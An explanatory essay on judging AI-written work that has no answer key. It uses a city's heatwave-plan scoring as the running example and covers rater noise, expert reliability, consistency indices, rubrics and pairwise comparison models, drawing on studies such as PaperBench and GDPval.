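# Evaluating AI outputs by expert judgment when there is no ground truth

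## What it means to judge AI work without an answer key

Expert evaluation without ground truth means asking knowledgeable people, or language models standing in for them, to judge work that has no answer key. AI systems now write many policy plans, scenarios, analyses and research proposals, which usually have no key as an arithmetic test does. *Ground truth* is an answer or outcome that someone has established independently of the raters, so that their judgments can turn out right or wrong. A *rater* is any person or model that judges an output, and a *panel* is a group of human experts who all judge the same set of outputs.

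Suppose a city wants a plan for its next heatwave. Staff give the same brief to two AI systems, and each system writes several plans. A panel of public-health and emergency planners scores every plan from 1 to 5 and gives one of them a 4.

It isn't obvious what the city has learned from the 4. It may mean that fewer people would die under this plan than under one that got a 2. It may mean that the plan would run as written, with the cooling centres open on time and somebody answering the phones. According to *Lethal Heat and Humidity Events*, people who evaluate real heat plans usually look at one of these two, outcomes or process, and a plan can do well on one but not the other. For example, alerts may go out on schedule to people who already have air conditioning. The 4 may also mean only that the plan covers the usual headings and reads well.

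The planners may not agree on what sort of judgment they are making. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) separates predictive judgments, which aim at a true value, from evaluative ones, which have no true value. A doctor who expects one treatment to work better than another is predicting, even though nobody will ever see how the same patient would have done on the alternative. A judge who decides the sentence for a crime is evaluating. A planner who gives a score of 4 could be making either kind of judgment.

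### Four reasons the answer is missing

The LessWrong post *benchmarking real work* (May 2026) calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate. According to the post, a task can be hard to evaluate because its goal is unclear or because it is hard to check whether anyone achieved a clear goal. Each reason has subtypes, and distinguishing them matters because different evidence helps in each case.

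Sometimes the outcome comes later. A heat plan's real test is the hot summers after a city adopts it, and even then the result is hard to interpret. In *The effectiveness of heat prevention plans in reducing heat-related mortality across Europe*, Urban, Huber and colleagues (2025) analyzed daily deaths and temperatures from 102 locations in 14 countries between 1990 and 2019. They estimated that heat plans were associated with 25.2% fewer deaths from extreme heat than the same places would have had without them (95% confidence interval 19.8% to 31.9%). The estimate falls to 15.2% when the summer of 2003 is excluded.

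They needed that much data because, as *Evaluations of heat action plans* points out, a fall in deaths after a plan starts can have other causes. An earlier comparison of nine cities, which Urban and colleagues cite, found that heat risk fell after 2003 in Rome and Paris, which had adopted plans, and also in Athens, which had not. So when the outcome comes late, the city needs both the outcome and an estimate of what would have happened without the plan, and one summer with few deaths isn't enough.

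The European study also includes a score quite close to the city's 1-to-5 score. The researchers gave each national plan points for the actions it included, weighted by how important 22 international experts had judged each action to be. They then sorted the plans into three classes and found little evidence that the higher classes protected people better (p = 0.19, meaning that differences this large would turn up about one time in five even if all the classes worked equally well). The expert weights could still be right, because the researchers could not verify whether local authorities carried out the national plans, and similar measures may work differently in different countries. But the result is a reason to doubt that a 4 on the city's scale means lives saved.

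In other cases somebody could find out the answer today, but it would take so much work that few people would do it for every output. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. The researchers wrote a *rubric* (a written list of criteria, with or without point values) for each paper with one of its original authors. The rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria in total. The researchers kept each criterion small enough for an expert who knows the paper to check in under 15 minutes, but grading a single attempt still took an expert tens of hours.

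To get around this, they had experts grade a sample and used those grades to test a cheaper grader, an *LLM judge*, which is a large language model instructed to score or compare outputs. The judge cost about $66 per attempt. Measured against the experts' grades, its F1 score was 0.83, where 1 is perfect and random guessing got 0.49. (F1 penalises both wrongly passing work and wrongly failing it.) When experts can't check everything, evaluators therefore need a carefully checked sample that resembles the rest of the work. Such samples will probably be needed more often, because AI can produce proposals with little effort and, as Jason Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, some solutions take far longer to verify than to propose.

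More checking does not help when experts disagree about the standard itself. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented mental-health messages on eight 5-point scales. The psychiatrists shared a rubric and had a 90-minute session beforehand to align their use of it, but their agreement was still poor. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight scales. The researchers follow a convention that counts anything under 0.40 as poor.

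The worst scale was the one for boundaries and disclaimers. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and explained in an interview that a reply deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. A colleague was content if the reply suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that this colleague scored 4. Averaging the two scores for those 163 replies gives 3, a rating that neither psychiatrist thought was right.

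Three raters are very few, and people can invent tidy reasons after the fact, but carelessness does not explain 163 out of 170. The experts' reasons are the useful evidence here, and whoever will use the scores then needs to decide which standard should count. A stricter rubric could force agreement, for example by capping the score at 2 when there is no explicit disclaimer, but someone would still have to defend that rule.

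Finally, there may be no single right answer even for one expert with a settled standard. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) calls a rating task *indeterminate* when an item may have several correct ratings. This covers both principled disagreement, like the psychiatrists', and ambiguity in the item or the criteria. A planner might think 3 and 4 equally fair for a heat plan that is strong on hospitals and thin on home visits, but write 4 because the form has room for only one number. If the organisers then treat 4 as the gold label, meaning the only correct rating, they will wrongly mark down an LLM judge that gave a 3. It would help to know every rating the planner would have accepted. There is also no one correct plan for a panel to look for, since a city can cope with heat by opening cooling centres or by sending people door to door.

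The heatwave plans have some of each problem. Deaths can be counted only after a heatwave, and a full-scale exercise would be expensive. The planners may also disagree about whether to save the most lives overall or protect the worst-off first, and several quite different plans could be good.

### Why this has become pressing

AI agents now produce long pieces of professional work that a client would once have ordered from a consultant or an engineer. *benchmarking real work* argues that existing tests of AI ability contain too few fuzzy tasks, and that long software projects done by people contain more of them. If so, high scores on checkable tasks are weaker evidence than they seem of how well agents do the rest of the job.

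AI safety has a harder version of the problem. Many researchers hope AI systems can take over part of alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. In a 2025 essay on that prospect, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the empirical part, because experiments can correct it as they do in ordinary science. Conceptual work is evaluated mostly by a method in which "humans think about it", and humans already disagree about which alignment research is good. Some decisive experiments also can't be run. The forum post *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out that nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence to see what happens. The UK AI Security Institute goes further in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), arguing that human approval does not indicate correctness on such tasks.

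### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how consistent the scores would be with other raters or on another occasion. *Validity* is how well the scores reflect the quality they are supposed to measure. The city wants validity, but reliability is much easier to test because it only requires a second set of scores. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, finds that evaluators seldom demonstrate either.

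Scores can be reliable but invalid. The review's example is a stable preference for longer answers when length has nothing to do with correctness. If every planner on the panel has that preference, they will agree with each other now and again next month, but they will have ranked the plans by length. Omissions can also make reliable scores invalid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, notes that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically missing part of its target. For example, a rubric with ten criteria on hospital capacity and none on old people who live alone could still give very consistent scores.

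Scores can also be noisy but valid on average. For example, four planners might consider all the right things but give a plan that deserves a 3 the scores 2, 4, 2 and 4 (illustrative numbers again). Each score is off by one point, but the average is correct. The noise still matters if the city has only one planner to ask. In classical test theory, the standard statistical account of test scores, the correlation between a score and anything else, including true quality, cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If a single planner's scores have a reliability of 0.25, their correlation with quality can be at most 0.5.

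Validity also depends on what the score is used for. The same 4 might be good evidence that a plan is complete and poor evidence that it would prevent deaths. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) separates the loose background concept, its explicit definition, the measuring instrument and the resulting measurements, which helps evaluators find where things go wrong. For the city, the loose concept is "a good heat plan", and the definition might be "a plan that would reduce deaths among residents over 75 within the existing budget". The instrument is the rubric with its 1-to-5 scale, and the measurements are the scores. Planners can apply a rubric faithfully and still mislead the city, because the rubric fits the definition badly or because the definition left out outdoor workers.

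### What goes into a score

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein treat a judgment as a measurement, with the human mind as the instrument. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, restate the idea for cancer doctors, who can draw the outline of the same tumour quite differently. Written as a sum, one rater's score for one plan on one day is

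$$S = Q + B + L + P + O$$

- $Q$ is the quality of the plan.
- $B$ is *shared bias*, an error that most raters make in the same direction.
- $L$ is *level noise*, which comes from the rater's general leniency or severity.
- $P$ is *pattern noise*, which comes from the rater's particular reaction to this plan.
- $O$ is *occasion noise*, the difference between this rater's judgment today and the same rater's judgment of the same plan on another day.

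The city's 4 might have come about like this, with illustrative numbers. The plan deserves a 3. It gains 0.5 because it is long and fluent, which impresses nearly everybody, and another 0.5 because this planner is generous with all plans. It loses 0.5 because she distrusts schemes that depend on volunteers, as this one does, and gains 0.5 because she read it on a good morning. The city sees only the total of 4.

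If the city asks more planners and they judge independently, the last three terms tend to cancel, because one planner's generosity offsets another's severity, but the shared bias remains. The panel's average would settle around 3.5, and each extra planner would make the city more confident in a number that is half a point too high. The comparison between the two AI systems is unaffected if the bias adds half a point to every plan. But if only long plans get the extra half point, and one system writes longer plans than the other, that system can score higher just because its plans are longer.

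Kahneman and his co-authors also break down the size of the errors. As Wahid and colleagues summarise it, the average squared error equals bias² + noise², and noise² equals level noise² + pattern noise². Noise therefore harms accuracy as much as the same amount of bias. Kahneman and his co-authors count occasion noise as part of pattern noise, but it has its own term above because detecting it requires a repeat rating by the same person. The noise can be large. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a typical performance rating has to do with the employee's actual performance.

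All of this assumes that $Q$ exists. That seems fair when the outcome is late or the check is expensive, because there is an answer even though the city doesn't have it. For the psychiatrists, it is a much bigger assumption. In this sum, the one who kept giving 2s looks like a rater with a lot of level noise on that scale. Jafari and colleagues reject that description because the low scores followed from a considered view of what a chatbot owes its users. On their account, the psychiatrists were scoring against different versions of $Q$, so an average of their scores is a compromise between those versions, and there is no reason to expect it to be closer to the truth than any one of them.

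## Choosing the experts: when their judgment deserves trust

The city also has to decide whose scores to ask for. Job title and years of service are easy to look up, but they are weak evidence of good judgment. Psychologists have spent decades comparing experts' judgments with later outcomes, and they found that experts did no better than a short formula or an interested amateur in some fields but were very good in others.

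That research needed outcomes, which the city doesn't have. But the city can still work out which of those fields its own task resembles.

### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts by simple statistical formulas. The forecasts were about things like academic success and violent behaviour. The formulas used only part of the information that the clinicians had, but according to Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they were more accurate in almost every case. (Gary Klein is a psychologist who studies how firefighters and other professionals make decisions on the job.)

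*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) again compared experts with formulas, this time across 136 studies, most of them from medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, while in the other 65, nearly half, there was no real difference. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

Formulas that beat expert judgment did not always predict well. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study of parole in Pennsylvania in which interviewers met each prisoner, had the file, and rated such things as the risk of future crime. Within a year, about a quarter of the people released had failed in some way. The interviewers' ratings did not predict who would fail. Their largest correlation with the outcomes was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a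 perfect one. A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22, which is better but still poor.

Dawes and colleagues also found a few exceptions, particularly in medicine. In two of them, the doctors had examined the patients in person, while the formula used only recorded data. The doctors may have noticed something useful that was missing from the data.

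### What Einhorn's pathologists saw

Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study is probably the most instructive of these for anyone designing a scoring form. Pathologists looked at biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that doctors could not then treat. They rated each slide on nine features they considered relevant to the severity of the disease, and also rated its overall severity. All the patients died, so Einhorn could compare both kinds of rating with how long each patient had lived.

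The psychologist Robyn Dawes reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the overall ratings had virtually no correlation with survival time, and that some of the correlations went in the wrong direction. Einhorn then combined the nine feature ratings by regression, which gives each rating the weight that best fits the known survival times. The combination did predict survival, though only modestly. Einhorn validated the formula after developing it, so the relationship was probably more than a fit to chance patterns.

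The pathologists had therefore seen things on the slides that mattered, but lost that information when they reduced it to one number. This happened even though they had more information than the formula did, because nine ratings can't record everything visible on a slide.

This is also the best argument for having experts at all. As Dawes puts it, experts are much better at choosing and coding information than at integrating it. Experts had to know which nine features to look for, recognise them in a smear of tissue, and say which direction was bad, because the regression could do none of that.

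The city can't copy Einhorn exactly, because his weights came from survival times and the city has no equivalent. Dawes's suggestion for such cases is to give every component the same weight. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated 0.19 with the ratings that faculty later gave the same people as graduate students. A fitted formula using test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college reached 0.38. Putting those three on a common scale and weighting them equally reached 0.48. (The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, so the exact gap doesn't mean much.)

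For the heatwave plans, this means asking each planner to score outreach, staffing, hospital capacity and other components separately, then adding up the scores. Equal weights work well when improving any component makes the plan better, regardless of the others. This is sometimes not true of heat plans. An excellent alert system does little good if residents have nowhere cool to go, yet a simple sum lets good alerts make up for missing cooling centres. An experienced planner would notice this, so it seems worth also asking for an overall score and examining the plans where it conflicts with the sum.

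Some expert error comes from inconsistency. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, using 861 patients with independently established diagnoses. For each clinician, he built a formula that imitated the clinician's judgments, and he tested both on new cases. Dawes reports that 26 of the 29 clinicians did worse than the formulas that imitated them. The formulas had no information that the clinicians lacked. The only plausible explanation, according to Kahneman and Klein, is that the clinicians' judgments were noisy and the formulas applied the same policy every time.

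### When experience produces skill

Experience did not help the political experts in Philip Tetlock's famous study, published in 2005. They were highly educated specialists, but their long-term forecasts of strategic and economic events were no more accurate than those of untrained people who read newspapers. This was clear some fifteen years after Tetlock started the study.

Kahneman and Klein blame the task, arguing that large-scale history is too complex to forecast far ahead, and even that doing so is impossible. That seems stronger than the result supports. Tetlock's specialists forecast about as well as newspaper readers, which shows that their knowledge didn't help them, but other methods or shorter-range questions might still work. Forecasting tournaments, including some on AI, can test this. Still, a panel rating the plausibility of an AI-written scenario for the 2040s would be in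 much the same position as those specialists.

Kahneman and Klein had expected to disagree about expertise. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually came up with a single option, imagined carrying it out, and acted on it if they found no problem. Kahneman, as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, had assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as sure when he assessed the next candidate.

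They ended up agreeing on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

- The environment has to be regular, meaning that there are stable relationships between cues an expert could notice and what happens next. The relationships can be statistical. Poker qualifies, because good bets pay off over time even though many individual bets lose.
- The expert needs enough opportunity to learn those regularities, through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback.

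Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who asked them about specific incidents found a range of cues, including some that had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

The conditions are not independent. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true. Reviewers of research proposals may have a milder form of this problem, since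 the projects they favour get funded and the ones they reject often never happen.

An earlier review by the psychologist James Shanteau fits the two conditions fairly well. He found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise*, meaning that a professional is skilled at some parts of the job but not others. They think it is the normal case. For example, an auditor may be reliable on accounts receivable but much less so on signs of fraud.

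Asking experts how sure they feel does not show which parts of their judgment to trust. Kahneman and Klein argue that correct and mistaken intuitions feel the same to the person having them, and that confidence often depends on how consistent the information is rather than how good it is. Flimsy, repetitive evidence therefore tends to make people overconfident. This is a particular worry with AI-written plans, because a language model can easily restate one weak assumption in five consistent, well-written sections.

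### A doctor, a planner and a philosopher

Suppose an emergency doctor has to judge an AI-written triage note, which summarises a new patient's condition and says how urgently they need care. The doctor largely meets both conditions. Bodies behave in fairly regular ways, and a patient whose note understated the danger will often get worse within hours, while the doctor is still on shift to see it. This feedback has gaps, because a patient sent home too early may go to a different hospital, and the doctor will never hear about it.

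Doctors' skill also varies from task to task. In the studies that Grove and colleagues collected, formulas beat clinicians by a wide margin at predicting throat infections and suicide attempts, among other things. And a doctor who reads only the note lacks the advantage that the doctors in the two medical exceptions had. A doctor who doesn't know that the patient was grey and sweating can't mark the note down for leaving that out. So the doctor's judgment of the urgency deserves a good deal of trust if the note is complete, and somebody who saw the patient should check whether it is.

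How far to trust the planner's score of the heatwave plan depends on what the score is about. Someone who has run emergency operations has probably learned, quickly and painfully, that volunteers don't turn up on the third day and that phone lists go out of date. These problems recur, planners get good feedback on them, and they affect whether the plan would run as written.

Planners have less chance to learn from experience which plans prevent deaths. One planner may see only a few severe heatwaves in a career, which is hardly enough to learn whether the plans that experts score higher save more lives. The European study could not detect such a difference in three decades of data. If the next heatwave is hotter than any the city has had, planners will also have had no chance to learn how the city responds to such heat. Kahneman and Klein describe a comparable case, in which a fire crew is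 in a skyscraper whose steel has unexpectedly lost its heat shielding. Fire still behaves regularly there, but the crew has had no chance to learn how it behaves in those conditions.

The philosopher judging an argument is the hardest case. Whether a conclusion follows from its premises is a very regular matter, and a colleague or a sharp student will usually correct a philosopher who gets it wrong. Mathematicians, whose work is similar in this respect, are on Shanteau's list of real experts. Philosophers also know the literature, so they can tell whether an argument fails to answer a well-known objection.

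But no event will ever show that the philosopher was wrong about the premises if they concern something like what people owe to future generations. The available feedback is what other philosophers think, and a philosopher can learn from years of it to predict the profession's reactions without getting any closer to the truth. The same difficulty affects the conceptual part of alignment research.

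Kahneman and Klein's conditions are about intuition, but a philosopher can also write out the reasons for a verdict, and someone else can check them without trusting the philosopher. This check helps a lot in finding faulty inferences, but less when the only reason left for accepting a premise is that it seems plausible.

### An index that needs no answer key

If outcomes are missing, it is still possible to check whether a rater behaves like a decent measuring instrument. A thermometer that shows 20 degrees in every room is useless, and so is one that shows a different temperature each time in the same room. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, turns this idea into a number. A rater scores a set of items, later scores the same items again, and gets credit for telling them apart and for repeating the earlier scores:

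$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\text{discrimination}}{\text{inconsistency}}$$

Discrimination is usually the mean square between items, which for two readings is twice the variance of the items' average scores. Inconsistency is the mean square within items, the average variance between two scores for the same item. Here are two planners who each read four heatwave plans twice (illustrative numbers):

| Plan | Planner A, first and second score | Planner B, first and second score |
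|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 3 |
| 2 | 3, 3 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| 4 | 5, 4 | 4, 3 |

Both planners changed two scores by one point, so both have an inconsistency of 0.25. But A's averages run from 1.5 to 4.5, which gives a discrimination of 3.5 and an index of 14. B's averages are all 3 or 3.5, which gives an index of about 0.67. With enough plans, someone scoring at random would get an index near 1, so B shows no sign of being able to tell these plans apart.

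Four plans are far too few for real use. If A had given plan 4 a 5 both times, the index would have been about 36 instead of 14. The index also depends on which plans are rated. If all four were equally good, an excellent rater would get a low index for correctly scoring them the same, so comparisons are fair only between raters who have read the same set.

The larger problem is that a rater can be consistently wrong. A planner who scored each plan by its number of cooling centres would separate the plans perfectly and never contradict an earlier score. The inconsistency would be zero and the index infinite, even if most of the people at risk could not leave home to reach a cooling centre. A bias that raters share does not lower the index either. A low index is therefore a reason to worry about a rater, but a high one is little evidence that the scores are right.

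Evidence on how well the index works is mixed. Weiss and Shanteau (2007) tried it on mental arithmetic, where they could compare it with measures that use the correct answers, and found that it worked reasonably well. Results for golf putting were similar. In simulated air traffic control, the index was more sensitive to improvement with practice than a count of operational errors. But arithmetic favors the index, because people who know how to multiply give consistent answers by getting them right.

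Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had a less encouraging result in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*. In the first of their two studies, qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rated the risk in a series of weather scenarios. The groups' CWS scores did not differ significantly, and flight experience was unrelated to the scores. The index may have missed something that pilots know, or flying hours may not teach people to judge weather risk on paper, but the scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

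### Picking the panel

The city should start from the criteria and look for people who have had feedback on each one. For the heatwave plans, that might look like this:

| What the score is about | Who has had feedback on it | How the feedback arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Would the centres open and the calls get made? | Emergency planners who have run real operations or exercises | Within hours or days |
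| Would residents who live alone accept help? | Outreach workers and district nurses | At the door |
| Is the medical advice right for frail patients? | Emergency doctors and geriatricians | Over days, for patients they see again |
| Would fewer people die? | Hardly anyone from personal experience; epidemiologists know the comparative studies | Over years, across many cities |

The city can keep the question in the last row, but an epidemiologist's reading of the evidence is worth more there than a planner's gut feeling.

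It is better to ask candidates about the cases they have worked on than about their years of experience. For example, they could be asked how many heat emergencies they have worked on and how they found out what went wrong. Recommendations from colleagues can help if the colleagues have seen the person's results and aren't just repeating a reputation. Raters should also be free to leave a criterion blank. Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters and engineers typically resist judging matters outside their competence, and raters can't do this if the form requires a score for every criterion.

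The city should include some of the plans twice, without announcing which. The two readings should be far enough apart that planners have to judge the plan again instead of remembering their score. For a distinctive plan, that could mean weeks. If a planner's two scores differ widely, the organisers should first ask why. The planner may have been careless, found both scores equally reasonable, or spotted a flaw the second time. A planner whose scores keep changing for no reason is a poor choice for a panel of three, but does less damage on a panel of fifteen.

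Finally, the organisers should record each planner's relevant experience and their confidence in each score. The city can then check whether confident scores were more repeatable than hesitant ones, and whether planners who had worked through heatwaves scored the plans differently from those who had only read about them. The organisers shouldn't give planners extra weight for being confident, though weighting them by their answers to test questions with known answers would at least be based on performance.

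## Choosing the form of the judgment: scores, comparisons or rubrics

The organisers could ask the planners for one score per plan, several scores per plan, the better of two plans, the odd one out of three, or answers to a list of yes-or-no questions. Each form records a different part of what the planners know.

### One overall score

To give a plan an overall score, the planner has to weigh every part of it against the others and place the result on a scale whose meaning is mostly left to the planner. Scoring is quick, since ten plans need only ten readings, and it can directly show whether a plan is good enough to adopt.

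Einhorn's pathologists lost information when they weighed their observations, but the scale causes a separate problem. If the form doesn't explain the difference between a 3 and a 4, a generous planner and a strict one can agree about a plan and still give it different scores. Organisers can reduce this problem by describing points on the scale. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) does this for critiques of philosophical and political arguments, which raters scored from 0 to 1. On its scale, a critique deserves about 0.5 overall if it poses a significant problem for the argument and has no extremely obvious answer.

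Such descriptions seem to work best near the ends of the scale. When the raters disagreed about whether a critique's strength was 0.01 or 0.1, they could usually find a concrete reason. Between about 0.2 and 0.8, their scores were sometimes almost 0.3 apart even though they could find no specific disagreement. So scoring heat plans out of 100 would probably not give the city much more information.

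### Separate scores, and questions nobody can answer

With separate scores, the planner judges one aspect at a time, and someone else can decide how much each aspect counts. Cooper and colleagues show how far this approach can be taken even when no answer to the underlying question is available.

One study set out to test how well language models reason about "conceptual questions", such as whether utilitarianism is true. Nobody has the answers to these questions or an accepted method for finding them, although arguments seem to help. Raters read a short text that defends a position and then rate a critique of that text, so they never have to say whether the position is true. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is irrelevant if the text only defends the theory for finite cases.

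Each critique gets seven scores from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique asserts is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down what it is arguing |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
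| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one objection |
| Overall | How good it is, starting from strength × centrality and adjusting for the rest |

One argument in the dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

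One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters all gave it 1 for centrality and 1 for clarity, but they gave it 0, 0 and 0.1 for strength, and 0, 0 and 0.05 overall. The objection is clear and would matter if it were right. But the first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone who thinks there are no moral obligations at all could accept it. Another critique finds the hidden "ought" in the second premise, because anyone who calls all her beliefs true is endorsing her moral beliefs too. It scored 0.95, 1 and 1 overall. If the raters had given only overall scores, nobody could tell whether the first critique was irrelevant, muddled or mistaken. (The language model Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.)

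Separate scores help only if raters can tell the dimensions apart, and centrality and strength are often hard to distinguish. Suppose a critique argues that approval voting is bad because it fails an essential criterion. Approval voting does fail it, but the criterion isn't important. One rater may call the critique central but weak, because it attacks the whole case for approval voting and doesn't succeed. Another may call it strong but peripheral, because it proves something that hardly matters. Cooper and colleagues therefore stopped comparing the two scores individually and now use their product, which is 0.2 whether a rater writes 1 × 0.2 or 0.2 × 1. Planners could have the same trouble with a heat plan that provides no transport to the cooling centres, because one might count the omission against outreach and another against facilities.

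The researchers measured agreement mainly by a weighted average of the gaps between two raters' scores, so 0 means identical ratings. Caspar Oesterheld's ratings differed from Emery Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on 209 critiques that both had rated. Two other raters differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.151 and 0.159 on smaller sets. GPT-5, the best model they tested, differed by 0.208 on the same 209 critiques.

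They also ran a closer test with 52 critiques. The raters' initial scores were between 0.081 and 0.127 from the average of everybody's final scores. After seven or eight hours of meetings, the range was 0.058 to 0.069, and only three large disagreements remained. People who talk for that long may converge for bad reasons, although these raters had instructions not to change a score just because others disagreed. One of the remaining disagreements was about a critique that relied on the intuition that someone born without legs is no freer to walk than someone whose government removed their legs at birth. Its overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78. Rating critiques reduces disagreement about the big questions, but some of that disagreement returns when an argument rests on an intuition that the raters don't share.

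The dataset's main weakness is its dependence on one person. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the next most active rater did 211, so most critiques have only her rating. Her first ratings in the 52-critique test were 0.123 from the final average. When she double-checked most of them, before seeing anyone else's, the distance fell to 0.077. She could also consult ratings by language models at that point, but felt that they added little beyond the second look. Other panels could try double-checking too, since it takes little extra work, but it can't remove whatever is peculiar to Cooper's own standards. A high score on this dataset is therefore mostly evidence that a model agrees with Cooper, though her judgments may be right.

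### The better of two plans

A planner who compares two plans doesn't need to know what a score of 4 means. If the planner is generally lenient, the leniency applies to both plans and cancels out, so comparing removes level noise. Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAlign*, trace the case for relative judgments to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927, and note that some teachers now assess students by comparing pairs of their work instead of marking each piece. But comparing doesn't reduce pattern noise, occasion noise or a shared bias towards long plans.

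The usual way to turn such comparisons into a scale is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each plan a positive number $q$, and the chance that plan A beats plan B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{q_A}{q_A + q_B}$$

The odds of A beating B are therefore $q_A/q_B$. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Each of those is odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.33. The odds of A beating C are the product of the two, because $q_B$ cancels:

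$$\frac{q_A}{q_C} = \frac{q_A}{q_B} \times \frac{q_B}{q_C} \approx 2.33 \times 2.33 \approx 5.44$$

Odds of 5.44 correspond to a probability of 5.44/6.44, or about 84%, so the model predicts that A beats C about 84% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Not having to compare every pair can save a lot of work, since ten plans make 45 pairs.

The prediction also tests the model. Suppose the planners compare A with C, and A wins only 70% of the time. That shortfall could easily be chance with 20 comparisons of each pair, but it is unlikely to be with 100, and the organisers should then suspect that the panel is divided. For example, 70% of the planners might always rank the plans A, B, C, while the other 30% always rank them C, B, A. Every pair would then split 70 to 30, including A and C. The Bradley-Terry model treats the minority's votes as errors, which should become rarer as the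 plans get further apart in quality, but here those votes reflect a different idea of a good plan.

If three equal groups rank the plans A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B two-thirds of the time and B beats C two-thirds of the time. From those results, the model predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, but C beats A two-thirds of the time. No single scale can represent this panel, even though each planner is consistent. One planner can also produce this pattern by focusing on cost in one pair and staffing in another, so it helps to check whether the pattern appears within individuals or only between them.

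### How GDPval used comparisons

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, used comparisons to test AI on professional work. Its tasks came from 44 occupations and were written by people who had worked in them for 14 years on average. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared the model's work with a human professional's. They received the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the work and justified their rankings in detail. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

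The blinding wasn't perfect, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally gave its own name. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the professionals.

To measure agreement, the researchers counted a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Agreement between two graders is 1 minus the absolute difference between their verdicts, averaged over the comparisons. By this measure, agreement was 71% among the experts and 66% between the experts and an automated grader built on GPT-5. Two graders who tossed coins to pick winners would get 50%, so the five-point gap is about a quarter of the experts' 21-point margin over chance. This one comparison isn't enough evidence to decide whether such a grader can stand in for experts.

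Graders also agreed most often on the weakest models, because they could easily tell those models' work from the professionals'. If models keep improving, graders may agree less even if they are just as careful.

Comparisons don't measure how good the outputs are in absolute terms. Multiplying every $q$ in the Bradley-Terry model by ten leaves all the probabilities the same, so ten dangerous plans could produce the same ranking as ten excellent ones. Including a professional's work in the comparisons helps, because readers have some idea of how good that is. But a loss to the professional still counts as one loss, whether the model left out a useful detail or gave advice that would injure someone.

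Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts how bad GPT-5's work was when it had lost to a professional's. The most common answer was that it was acceptable but worse than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic". In another 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's. A city choosing an AI system to write its heat plans would want to know about the 3%, which the win rate doesn't show.

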